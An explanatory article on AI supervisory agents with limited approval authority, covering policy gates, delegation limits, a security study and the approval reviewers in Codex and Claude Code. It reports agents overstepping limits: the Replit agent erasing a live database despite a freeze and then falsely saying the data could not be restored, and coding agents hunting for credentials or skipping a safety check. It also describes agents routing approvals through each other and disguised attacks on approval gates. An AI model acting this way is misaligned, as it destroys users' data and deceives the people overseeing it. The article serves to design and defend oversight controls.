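# AI supervisors with limited approval authority in multi-agent systems

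## What it means for an AI agent to hold approval authority

An AI agent is a computer program that works through a task in several steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, with software that connects it to tools such as email, a web browser or a company's ordering system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the agent's work as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through one of its tools, observes the result and starts again. The software around the model can interrupt this loop at an approval checkpoint, where the agent has to wait for permission before its next action.

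A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. Worker agents carry out tasks and ask for approval when an action needs it. A supervisory agent is an AI agent whose job is to approve or refuse the actions that worker agents propose. Its approval authority is the power to let one particular proposed action go ahead. This authority comes from a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agents act. An approval limit restricts the authority by money, size, type of action or time. Escalation means passing a request that exceeds the limit to someone else, usually a person.

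### The purchasing example

A company might use several purchasing agents to buy office supplies. Each can search suppliers' catalogues and fill in an order, but no order goes out without approval. A supervisory agent may approve purchases of up to $500 each and up to $5,000 a day in total. A human finance controller decides on anything larger. The controller alone sets the limits, the list of permitted suppliers and each agent's permissions.

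The company is invented, but its purchasing agents resemble products on sale. In August 2026 the financial-technology firm Mercury launched payment cards for AI agents, PYMNTS reported in *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026). Such cards let agents buy supplies and book travel, and PYMNTS says businesses keep control through spending limits, merchant restrictions and approval policies. *Provable Compliance* (2026), which proposes a protocol for checking agents' transactions, gives the example of a procurement agent that may pay for approved cloud services up to $5,000 a transaction and $25,000 a month. Those limits apply to an agent that spends, whereas the $500 and $5,000 in the purchasing example apply to an agent that rules on other agents' spending and never places an order itself.

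Suppose a purchasing agent finds that one office is low on printer toner and wants to buy eight cartridges for $320. The request goes through five steps.

The purchasing agent proposes a purchase by filing a request, which by itself buys nothing. According to AWS's guidance on human review, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a good request describes the action, explains the agent's reasoning, assesses the impact and lists what the agent has done so far. An AI reviewer needs much the same information.

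**Limit check.** A policy gate, which is ordinary software outside any model that allows or blocks an action by fixed rules, compares the request with the controller's settings. Let *a* be the amount of the new request, *P* the money already paid out today and *R* the money reserved for purchases that have not yet gone through. The request is within the supervisor's limits if

*a* ≤ 500 and *P* + *R* + *a* ≤ 5,000.

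With $4,100 paid and $500 reserved, the toner brings the day's total to $4,920 and passes. A further $150 request would bring it to $5,070, over the daily limit, so the gate would send it to the controller despite its small size. The gate also checks the supplier against the list. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, likewise counts outstanding reservations towards an agent's rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. Reservations matter when two requests arrive at once and the remaining budget covers only one. In a worked case in *Provable Authority* (2026), another proposed protocol, one payment reserves the remaining budget and the other gets a notice that too little is left.

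The word "approve" can be misleading when applied to these gates. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of agents, the rule check returns one of four results: allow, deny, modify or approve. There, "approve" means that a further authority must still approve the action before it can run. The toner request would therefore get the result "approve" at the gate before anyone had approved it.

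**Decision.** The supervisory agent reads the request and approves it, refuses it or escalates it. It makes the judgements that the fixed rules leave open. For example, the same $320 order for eight toner cartridges may be sensible for a busy office and absurd for an office with a single printer. A false approval lets through an action that the supervisor should have refused, and a false refusal blocks one that it should have approved. The company also has to settle what happens if the supervisor makes no decision. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request moves to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default, which for toner would mean not buying it.

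Once the supervisor approves an order, the purchasing agent places it. The approval must cover only that order, or the agent could get approval for toner and buy something else. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for delegation between agents, addresses this with a single-use token tied to the exact action, its details and the session in which the agent asked. The token contains a hash, a short code computed from the request that changes if any detail does, so a token issued for eight cartridges would not work for eighty.

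The system records the decision. AWS asks for the reviewer's identity, the reasons and the time. For an AI reviewer, identity presumably has to include the model and the version of its instructions, since either can change while the name stays the same.

### Approving, making rules and directing

If a purchasing agent asks for an $800 desk, the gate sends the request to the finance controller. The supervisory agent's limit stays at $500 even after the controller approves the purchase. *Provable Authority* states this rule for a payment agent with limits of $5,000 and $25,000. A person's approval of one larger payment does not expand what the agent may do by itself, and the system tests the agent's next proposal against the same limits.

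The controller could instead have dealt with the desk by raising the supervisor's limit to $1,000. That would have used rule-making power, the power to change limits, policies, permissions or who holds them. Unlike an approval, which affects one purchase, a new limit affects every purchase until someone changes it back. An agent that can change its own $500 limit effectively has no limit. *AESP* therefore requires a human to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions, in some cases with a biometric check such as a fingerprint.

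The power to direct is the power to give other agents tasks, instructions or permissions, or to create and stop them. It looks harmless beside rule-making, because telling an agent to check the toner spends no money. Combined with approval authority it is a different matter. A supervisor that could instruct a purchasing agent to request something, and then approve the request, would control the transaction from both ends. In the purchasing example the supervisory agent has neither of these further powers:

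| Action | Purchasing agent | Supervisory agent | Finance controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a purchase | Yes | No | No |
| Approve a purchase within the $500 and $5,000 limits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approve a purchase beyond those limits | No | No | Yes |
| Place an approved order | Yes | No | No |
| Change limits, supplier lists or permissions | No | No | Yes |
| Give agents tasks, create them or stop them | No | No | Yes |

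The supervisory agent's column contains a single "Yes". The agent can refuse the toner request, but it cannot tell the purchasing agent to look for a cheaper brand, add a cheaper supplier to the list or suspend an agent that keeps requesting too much. It can only refuse again or escalate. Permissions fall under both rule-making and directing, because changing what an agent may do changes the rules and also steers that agent.

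Few agent products draw the lines this way, and the word "supervisor" adds to the confusion. In much software it means an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to other agents and combines their results. A tutorial from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, sets up a "supervisor" that routes user requests to a calendar agent or an email agent and combines the answers. A person approves, edits or rejects each email before the system sends it. The data company Databricks had a product called Supervisor Agent, which it now classes as legacy. According to Databricks' *Use Supervisor Agent to create a coordinated multi-agent system (legacy)*, it delegates tasks among up to 50 agents and tools and combines the results, but asks the user to approve every web search. Research papers use the word in the same way. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with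 Large Language Models* (2026), a supervisor "assigns work and combines responses".

An orchestrator directs other agents but may have no approval authority, while the supervisory agent in the purchasing example can approve but not direct. This difference affects what can be concluded from a finished task. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) points out that orchestrators for coding agents check whether an agent followed the procedure and reported that it was done, but do not establish that the code is correct. An organisation that treats those checks as proof of correct code has skipped the approval. One program can both direct and approve, and much of the dispute about AI supervisors is over whether it should.

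### What the design borrows from company finance

Companies have long given employees limited authority to approve spending. They usually set the limits in a delegation-of-authority matrix, a table that shows which position may approve which kind of commitment and up to what amount. *Delegation of Authority Practices & Guidance* (Morrison, 2025) reports on a survey of Society for Corporate Governance members, 79% of whose companies have a formal or written policy with approval thresholds. EY's article on the same survey, *How delegation of authority (DOA) can enhance operational efficiency*, says that most such policies start with the board of directors and delegate authority down through the layers of the organisation. A matrix from Emory University has separate rows for purchase requests under $1,500, under $100,000 and above $100,000, with other bands for invoices and contracts. Where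 a row marks more than one position, all of them must approve.

These tables come with rules about delegation. At Canada's Department of National Defence, signing authority belongs to a position identified by its title, and the department's *Control of Financial Signing Authorities* bars whoever holds the position from delegating that authority to a subordinate. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Delegation of Financial Signing Authority Policy* lets employees delegate, but only within their own dollar limits. Computer scientists use the term attenuation for the same idea, that delegated authority cannot exceed the delegator's own. Under the university's policy, the person who first received the authority stays accountable for how others use it, so in the purchasing example the finance controller would be accountable for the supervisory agent's approvals. However, the policy also restricts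 signing authority to university employees, so as written it does not allow an AI approver.

The other borrowed principle is separation of duties, which holds that no party should be able to complete a sensitive transaction alone. For example, NIST's glossary entry *Separation of Duty (SOD)* says that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. A system can enforce the principle in advance, by defining roles that no user may combine, or at the moment of use. The two-person rule does the latter by letting any authorised user take the first step and any other authorised user take the second. *Provable Compliance* applies a version of this rule to a file of bank transfers. The system releases no payment until two approvers have approved exactly the same file.

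The purchasing example assigns roles in advance. Purchasing agents request and order, the supervisory agent approves, and no agent can change roles. OWASP's *Separation of duties*, a short entry from a software-security foundation, would also separate whoever monitors an action from whoever approves it or carries it out. By that standard, the supervisory agent should have no control over the log of its own decisions. The controller's role in the table fits the principle less well, since one person sets the rules, directs the agents and approves the large purchases. The example limits the agents but relies on trust in the controller, so a cautious company might divide the controller's powers too.

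### Limits that are not sums of money

Many actions agents propose have no price. A company might let a supervisory agent approve software changes of up to 200 lines of code and send longer ones to an engineer. *Bounded Agents* restricts an agent by the type of action, the resource affected and the classification of the data, so an agent with access to public documents might have no access to medical records. It also blocks prohibited combinations of actions. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a customer file or email an outside address, but not to do one after the other. Permissions can also be limited by time, and *AESP* allows temporary permissions alongside an agent's permanent ones.

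Reversibility is perhaps the most useful of these measures, because it tracks how hard a mistake would be to undo. AWS sorts agents' actions into three classes by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk actions run while a human operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval. The scheme has no AI approver. A company that wanted one would have to define another class for actions that warrant a decision but whose consequences it could still repair if the decision were wrong.

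Unlike these other measures, money can be added up meaningfully. A cap of $5,000 a day sets a definite limit on spending. A cap of 2,000 changed lines a day is much less meaningful because a single line can switch off a password check, and there is no obvious way to total a day's partly reversible actions.

People who design and study these systems disagree about how much of this authority an AI agent should have. Some would leave approval to people and fixed rules, and would let no AI agent approve another agent's actions. Others would accept an AI approver with narrow limits, provided that people keep the power to make rules and direct agents. Some of the coding tools that *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines already have such an approver. A third group would give AI supervisors powers close to those of a human manager, so that they could approve agents' requests,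 assign them work, adjust their permissions and stop them.

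## The case for leaving approval to people and fixed rules

Some designers would remove the supervisory agent from the purchasing example. The policy gate would approve the $320 toner order by itself, because the supplier is on the list and the amount is within the limits. The $800 desk would go to the finance controller, as before. Language models would still search catalogues and fill in orders, but none could approve any request.

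This view goes further than a ban on self-approval. Oracle A-Team's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* gives its core rule as "an agent never approves its own action", and the Oracle engineers enforce it with a policy engine, which does the job of the policy gate. A separate supervisory agent could satisfy that rule, since it decides only on requests from other agents. The stricter view rests on doubts about how separate two agents really are. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, quotes an analysis by the firm Kovrr, which says that separation of duties works because people cannot approve their own requests, whereas agents can do so by routing them through each other. If that happens, every order can carry two agents' names without having been independently checked.

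### Accountability, predictability and enforcement

When a purchase goes wrong, somebody has to answer for it. A controller who approved a bad order can explain the decision and lose the authority to make another. A policy gate can do neither, but a person wrote its rules, so whoever set the $500 limit answers for the orders it lets through. Responsibility is harder to assign when a supervisory agent approves the order. The controller chose the model and wrote its instructions, but no person judged that this order was sensible. The agent can produce an explanation on request, but Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, warns that a model's explanation is not a faithful record of what caused the decision.

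The gate has a clearer advantage in predictability. Given the same request and the same settings, it returns the same answer, so the controller can try a new rule on last month's orders before switching it on. A model may answer the same request differently, and Jing points out that the companies hosting these models may change them without notice. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control layer for agents, requires decisions that an auditor can replay and a gate that blocks the action when part of the system fails. It argues that no system can offer verifiable control without such properties, however good its model. A better model makes fewer false approvals, but the company still cannot work out in advance what the model will approve.

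People are not predictable either. Two controllers may disagree about the same desk, and one controller may decide differently on different days. So the case for giving consequential decisions to people has to rest mostly on accountability, while predictability is the main reason to leave routine ones to rules.

The remaining reason is that an instruction to a model does not guarantee compliance. A model told to "ask before you buy anything over $500" may give the instruction too little weight, and nothing then stops the purchase. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* gives an example from July 2025, when the software business community SaaStr was building an application with Replit, a coding service with an AI agent. On the ninth day, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code, the agent ran a destructive change on the live database and erased records of about 1,200 executives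 and 1,200 companies. It then claimed that nobody could restore the data, which was false. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had working credentials for the live database. A gate that rejected every database change during the freeze would have stopped this one, regardless of how the agent interpreted its instructions.

### From request to receipt

People who hold this view have to define approval in some detail, because a loose definition gives the agent back the discretion that the approval step took away.

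The process starts when the purchasing agent fills in a structured request with separate fields for the supplier, product code, quantity, price and delivery address. In Jing's system, requests of this kind use a fixed list of operations, so the gate does not have to interpret a free-form command. The UT Austin lecture contrasts this with approving a goal, such as "fix grades and notify everyone". The agent then works out which grades to change, what values to enter and whom to notify only while it is running, so whoever approved the goal has not approved any of those details.

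The gate then checks the request against fixed rules. UT Austin separates four questions that the single word "valid" would combine: whether the fields are complete, whether the things they name exist, whether this agent may ask for this action, and whether a person has accepted this exact version. For example, an order can be complete and name a real desk but still use a supplier that the company does not allow.

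If the rules are enough to decide a request, the gate issues the approval. Otherwise a person sees the exact fields and decides. The approval carries a hash of the request, the approver's identity, an expiry time and a random number that the system accepts only once. In UT Austin's sample code, an approval expires after 15 minutes. Jing's system refuses the request if no person answers.

A loosely specified approval can cover orders the controller did not intend. Suppose she approves "a desk for the new hire, $800". The desk she had in mind sells out, so the agent orders a different one at the same price from a supplier that does not accept returns. Or the supplier's website times out, the agent tries again, and two desks arrive. All of these orders fit the description. If the approval is tied to the exact order and can be used only once, the substitute order fails because its hash differs,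 and the repeat order fails because the first used up the approval.

Even a hash can cover the wrong thing. An early version of Jing's system hashed the request but did not check the file that would run, so an agent could get a harmless file approved and change it afterwards. In a test, two of seven variants of this trick deleted a decoy file. After Jing tied the approval to the file's exact contents, none of the seven ran. An early version also blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval, and making approvals single-use raised that to 100%. For purchases, the equivalent is to hash the order that goes to the supplier rather than the form the controller read, which may no longer match it.

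*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, counts an approval as used even when the tool that should carry out the action fails. If an order for a desk times out, the controller must approve it again before the agent can retry. The agent can't tell whether the supplier received the first order, and approving the purchase again is less trouble than buying a second desk by mistake.

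Before the order goes out, the system has to check again that the approval still holds. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release and then loses its only approval before acting. It reports that LangChain's software and the OpenHands kit for building agents execute approved actions without rereading the approval or the state of the outside world. It proposes commit-time authorization, which requires a complete and current justification when the action takes effect. The desk order would need an approval that the controller has not withdrawn, a supplier still on the list and a price still at $800.

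The desk order would also depend on the new hire still coming, which the recheck might not verify. The method requires the company to list in advance the facts an approval depends on and whose confirmation counts for each. If nobody listed the new hire still coming as a condition, the recheck would pass even after the hire had withdrawn, and the desk would still be delivered.

The receipt comes last and records what the system expected to happen and what actually happened. It should include evidence from an outside source, such as the supplier's order number and the amount charged, because an agent's own account can be false, as the Replit agent's was about the lost data. Systems with many agents can also lose records when several processes write to a log at once. In Jing's log, 9.66% of records disappeared with two simultaneous writers and 31.32% with eight. Locking the file reduced the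 loss to zero but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

### Jing's test of the design

Jing's study is a September 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher. It tests a system that puts a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor between the agent and the computer's operating system. The 313 test cases include 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 attempts to get a disguised dangerous operation past the checks. The rest involve tampering with approvals or breaking part of the system, for example by removing the policy file.

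Jing ran eight variants of the system, from one with no checks to one with all of them. The main measure is effective attack success, the share of disguised attempts that a variant permits. It leaves out five attempts that could never have run, so the main comparison rests on 117. Four of the variants show most of the pattern:

| Variant | Effective attack success | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
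| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox, an operating-system restriction on which files a program can change, accounts for the whole drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. It limits the damage from actions that the gate wrongly let through but plays no part in approving them, and Jing says that crediting this gain to the approval design would be a mistake. A purchasing agent's nearest equivalent to a sandbox is having no payment card or supplier password of its own, so that an order the gate wrongly lets through cannot be paid for.

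The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attempts that could test the real sandbox, five (7.6%) had an effect, but they were not the five that the simulation had predicted would succeed, so the similar rates are less reassuring than they look. Switching the sandbox off gave better evidence that it works. In 88 paired runs, this changed 45 attempts from refused to executed and none from executed to refused.

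The false refusals also came from the sandbox. The gate refused no ordinary task, but it allowed work in some places where the sandbox blocked the agent from writing. Making their permissions match should remove some of these refusals. There were only six false refusals in 54 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

Jing also tested three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) without a gate. The models were told to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action, and then decided 150 cases five times each. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Jing counted "ask for confirmation" as permission, assuming that an agent with nobody to ask would grant its own request. The gate's requests for confirmation were counted the same way, so this choice does not favour the gate. Where a controller is there to answer, however, some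 of those operations would have waited for a reply, so 78.1% overstates the danger.

The inconsistency is harder to dismiss. Jing set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, to zero, yet repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. A company could hardly tell its auditors what policy such an approver followed. The gate's decision on a given action does not depend on which model proposed it. The gate also incurred no model fees, while the three models cost an average of $0.22 per attempted decision.

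This is strong evidence against relying on an instruction, but weaker evidence against a supervisory agent that sits behind a gate and reviews other agents' requests, because Jing did not test one. The study also excluded collusion between agents, so it has no result on Kovrr's worry about agents that approve each other's requests. Jing does not reject models as reviewers, and suggests as future work that a model could check questions of context while fixed rules make the final decision on whatever they can specify.

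### Which decisions go to people

A company that adopts this view still has to decide which actions it can leave to rules and which need a person. AWS recommends writing its three classes of action as policies that a gateway enforces before the agent can act. UT Austin's lecture uses five tiers. Reading files needs no approval, sending email or publishing grades needs a person's approval of the exact action, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. The tier depends on an action's consequences, however easy the action is to perform. For example, ordering a custom-made desk takes one click, but the company cannot return it.

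The decision about which actions need a person's approval has to be made outside the agent, because an agent that could label its own purchase "routine" could in effect approve it. Guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) calls for a person to sign off on high-impact actions. According to CyberScoop, the guidance leaves it to the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

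OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of 191 testable security requirements, comes close to the strict view. One requirement, as Jing cites it, is that application logic or a policy engine, never the model, must enforce access-control decisions. How much this rules out depends on what counts as access control. It surely includes whether a purchasing agent may order from a given supplier. But whether an office needs eight toner cartridges is a different kind of question, and a company could let a supervisory agent answer it after the policy engine has determined that the agent may order from that supplier.

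Google's payment protocol for agents, AP2, applies this approach to shopping. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of signed approval, called mandates. A Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and a Payment Mandate linked to the same basket proves to the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. If the user is present, she signs the final basket on a screen that no language model may operate. If she will be absent, she signs a set of limits beforehand, and the shopping agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The protocol then requires the merchant and the payment companies to check the purchase against her limits using deterministic code.

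AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set, such as the amount, the permitted merchants and the dates. In its example, the user allows up to $200 at one merchant for an hour, and 13 seconds later the agent signs a purchase for $199. No second model reviews it. AP2 therefore supports using fixed code to enforce limits, but the agent can still choose anything within them. The same page also shows how a rule can be written incorrectly. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, which would cap the purchase at about a dollar if taken literally.

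The EU's AI Act, the main law that people cite for human oversight, requires less than this view does. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. The article does not require a person to approve each action. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is the only case where two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and there are exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. A supervisory agent whose decisions a controller could reverse might well comply.

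Article 14 also does not apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The original date was 2 August 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites late technical standards as one of the reasons for changing the rules. An agent that buys toner would probably not count as high-risk anyway, but one that screens job applicants would be more likely to.

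Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law makes the providers of AI systems too responsible for this awareness and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Automation bias is a problem for the strict view because a controller who accepts whatever the purchasing agent recommends adds very little judgement, even though the company can record a named person as the approver.

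### Whether fixed rules can judge context

The main objection is that much of what a good approver knows has never become a rule. Thoughtworks argues that in company spending, experienced employees know why a rule exists and when an exception makes sense, but much of that knowledge is unwritten. A gate that checks only for a permitted supplier and a price under $500 can't take into account that the office has one printer, or that the company plans to close that office next month. Limits can also miss purchases that are harmless individually but harmful together.

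Context can also be false. Thoughtworks reports that researchers testing AP2 manipulated the information on which an agent based its purchase. In such an attack, the signatures and payment work as designed, but the user gets something she did not want. A gate would not catch this because the transaction breaks none of its rules.

Defenders of fixed rules can answer that a gate only has to detect when context might matter and send the request to someone who can judge it. Thoughtworks itself proposes something similar. Cheap, well-defined purchases would go through under fixed caps, while a new supplier, a long contract or an unusual change in buying patterns would trigger further checks. Irreversible actions might need a person's approval whatever their price. Software can detect most of these triggers without an AI model. A rule that compares toner orders with the number of printers in each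 office would catch the eight cartridges, provided somebody thought of the rule and kept the printer count up to date.

A gate can also refer every request that its rules do not clearly cover to the controller, but reviewing these requests takes time. For example, if the purchasing agents file 200 requests a day and each referral takes three minutes, rules that settle 90% of requests leave the controller with 20 to review, which takes an hour a day. If stricter rules settle only 70%, she spends three hours on 60 requests, and approval fatigue becomes a risk. Thoughtworks rejects human approval of every purchase because it would remove the practical benefit of letting agents buy things.

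The strict view is therefore most convincing for decisions that need little judgement, such as metered purchases of computing time within a fixed budget, and for irreversible decisions, which are few enough for people to take carefully. It is least convincing where there are many modest, repairable decisions that depend on circumstances, as in office purchasing.

A model could help with these without any power to approve. The company could let it refuse a request or send it to the controller, but not let it approve anything the rules would block. A deceived model might hold up good orders or miss a bad one, but it could not get an order past the gate that the rules forbid. This arrangement fits the strict view only while the rules would be acceptable without the model. If the controller raises the gate's limit from $500 to $2,000 because the model usually catches the odd orders, that condition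 no longer holds. An $1,800 order then goes through whenever the model doesn't object, so the model is in effect approving it.

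## The case for an AI approver with narrow limits

The second group would openly give a model limited power to approve. In the purchasing example, the supervisory agent would take over small decisions that can be corrected later and that fixed rules handle badly. The finance controller would still decide on larger purchases and any changes to the limits.

Most experience with such approvers comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both gained an AI approver in spring 2026. Most published evidence comes from these two companies, which have an interest in showing that their approvers work.

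### What constant prompts do to users

With manual approval, a coding agent stops and waits before any action outside its permissions, even fetching a web page. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how Codex users react. Some switch to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox no longer blocks anything. Some write standing permissions that are far too broad. Inside OpenAI, for example, a sizable minority of users let the agent run any command beginning with "python", which is enough to run almost any program. Others keep the approval prompts but approve commands they don't understand, because they are tired or lack the expertise.

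Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Users approve 97% of the prompts they do see. That approval rate is weaker evidence than the other figures, since most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. For comparison, OpenAI's AI reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. An Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence of inattention, as most of them approved a dangerous command placed among routine ones.

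Many careful developers also approve some actions without looking closely. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure is self-reported and does not measure how often harm followed.

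In the purchasing example, a controller who tires of 60 requests a day might raise the gate's limit from $500 to $2,000. Nobody would then review the orders between those amounts. A supervisory agent that caught only some of the bad ones would still protect the company better than no review. However, if the controller had been reading every request properly, replacing her with the same agent might protect the company less.

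Better rules would also reduce the number of prompts, without any AI approver. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the Codex approver, recommends trying this first. For example, a developer can let the agent write to one scratch folder or run the command that tests a program, instead of allowing every command that starts with "python". The case for an AI approver therefore depends on the requests that remain after a company has improved its rules as far as it reasonably can.

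### Separating the approver from the task

Trębacz and colleagues say that optimising the main agent to complete tasks pushes it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents. One agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another tried to deploy software, failed a safety check and reran the command with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic calls this overeagerness because the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

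A separate approver only has to decide whether one proposed action should run. It doesn't also have to deploy the software. According to Trębacz and colleagues, making this decision in a separate model call also lets developers test, monitor and improve the approval policy without changing the agent that does the work.

Separating the two agents' roles removes a conflict of interest but does not make the agents independent. The reviewer in Auto-review is also a Codex agent, and in April 2026 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. If a gap in training leads the working agent to misjudge a command, a reviewer from the same company may make the same mistake.

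### How Auto-review handles a request

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which also controls its network access. Auto-review does nothing while the agent stays inside the sandbox. Codex sends a request to the reviewer instead of the user when the agent asks to run a command with wider permissions, reach a blocked network address, edit a file outside its permitted folders, use a tool whose settings call for approval, or open a new website in its browser.

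Some requests still go to the user. Codex needs the user's approval to operate an application on their computer through a feature called Computer Use. *Codex CLI Guardian Approval* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for developers, adds that Codex treats requests for additional permissions as a separate category and always sends them to the user.

The reviewer reads a shortened transcript and the exact action that needs approval. According to OpenAI, the transcript usually contains the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the agent's relevant tool calls and their results. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing facts with read-only checks, but rarely does.

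The AI approver then considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely impact of the action. It may approve an action that looks risky if the user explicitly asked for it. The default policy aims to block actions such as sending passwords or private data to untrusted destinations, hunting for credentials, weakening security broadly or permanently, and causing destruction that may be irreversible.

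The reviewer returns its decision with a reason. If it approves, the action runs. If it refuses, Codex passes the reason to the working agent and tells it not to pursue the same result through a workaround. The agent must then either take a materially safer route or stop and ask the user.

An agent could also use these reasons to find out what gets past the reviewer. Codex therefore interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten refusals among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. Any result other than a refusal resets the first count, so an agent that alternated harmless requests with bad ones would never reach three in a row. Codex would still stop it at its tenth refusal.

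The user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry. It sees that the user has approved the action, but can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. In a company, the AI reviewer can therefore block the employee whose approval it normally replaces, because the company's policy ranks above the employee's wishes.

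OpenAI calls the design "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Turning on Auto-review does not give the agent more folders to write to, switch on its network access or weaken the protection of sensitive files. If the reviewer lets one command contact a website, the sandbox still restricts the next command, just as the controller can approve one desk without raising the $500 limit.

This accurately describes the settings but understates the practical change. The reviewer can approve commands all night while the developer sleeps, so more actions will leave the sandbox even though the written permissions are the same. The reviewer also has no equivalent of the $500 limit. Fixed rules determine which requests reach it, but how much harm an approved command could do depends mostly on a policy that a model has to interpret. Companies can add firmer limits. For example, a configuration OpenAI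 published blocks every request to the text-sharing site Pastebin.

### What happens to 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and run without review. The agent asks to run the other 720 outside the sandbox, and the reviewer approves 713 and refuses seven. After four of the refusals, the agent finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user.

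With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. With auto-review, only three do. That is 240 times fewer, consistent with OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often. The reviewer approves 713 of the 720 requests (99.0%). If we include the actions that never left the sandbox, 9,993 of 10,000 actions (99.93%) go ahead as first proposed.

These numbers measure convenience, not how many of the 713 approvals or seven refusals were mistakes. If even 1% of the approvals were wrong, the reviewer would have let through about seven bad actions, as many as it refused in total. OpenAI tested the reviewer's judgement separately, on artificial cases, because its ordinary internal work contains too few dangerous requests.

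The ratios also depend on where a company draws the boundary, as OpenAI acknowledges. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, has a similar approver that blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, against about 1% in OpenAI's snapshot. Cursor's fixed rules may filter out more of the harmless actions before review, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean its approver is stricter. About 7% of chats with Cursor's approver lead to at least one interruption.

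### How Anthropic's auto mode differs

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). As in Codex, fixed rules settle most actions before they reach a model. The agent can freely read and search files and run commands that the user has specifically allowed. It can also edit files inside the project, because developers can inspect those edits later in version history. Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and most other actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one.

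When Claude Code enters auto mode, it suspends the user's broadest permission rules, such as one that allows every Python command. Anthropic explains that these rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Suspending them directly addresses the habit of granting overly broad permissions, which constant prompts encourage, although Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

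Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material, reasons step by step and makes the decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so only the doubtful ones need the slower reasoning. The second stage approves many harmless actions that the first would have blocked, along with a few dangerous ones.

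The classifier receives less information than OpenAI's reviewer. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes the tool results because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. A separate detector scans the tool results and warns the working agent.

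With this design, the classifier can miss relevant facts. If the agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job in a list or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation after tests in which adding the removed material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. It has since restored some context in a controlled form. For example, before a command that could discard work, the classifier now sees which files have changes not yet saved to the project's history.

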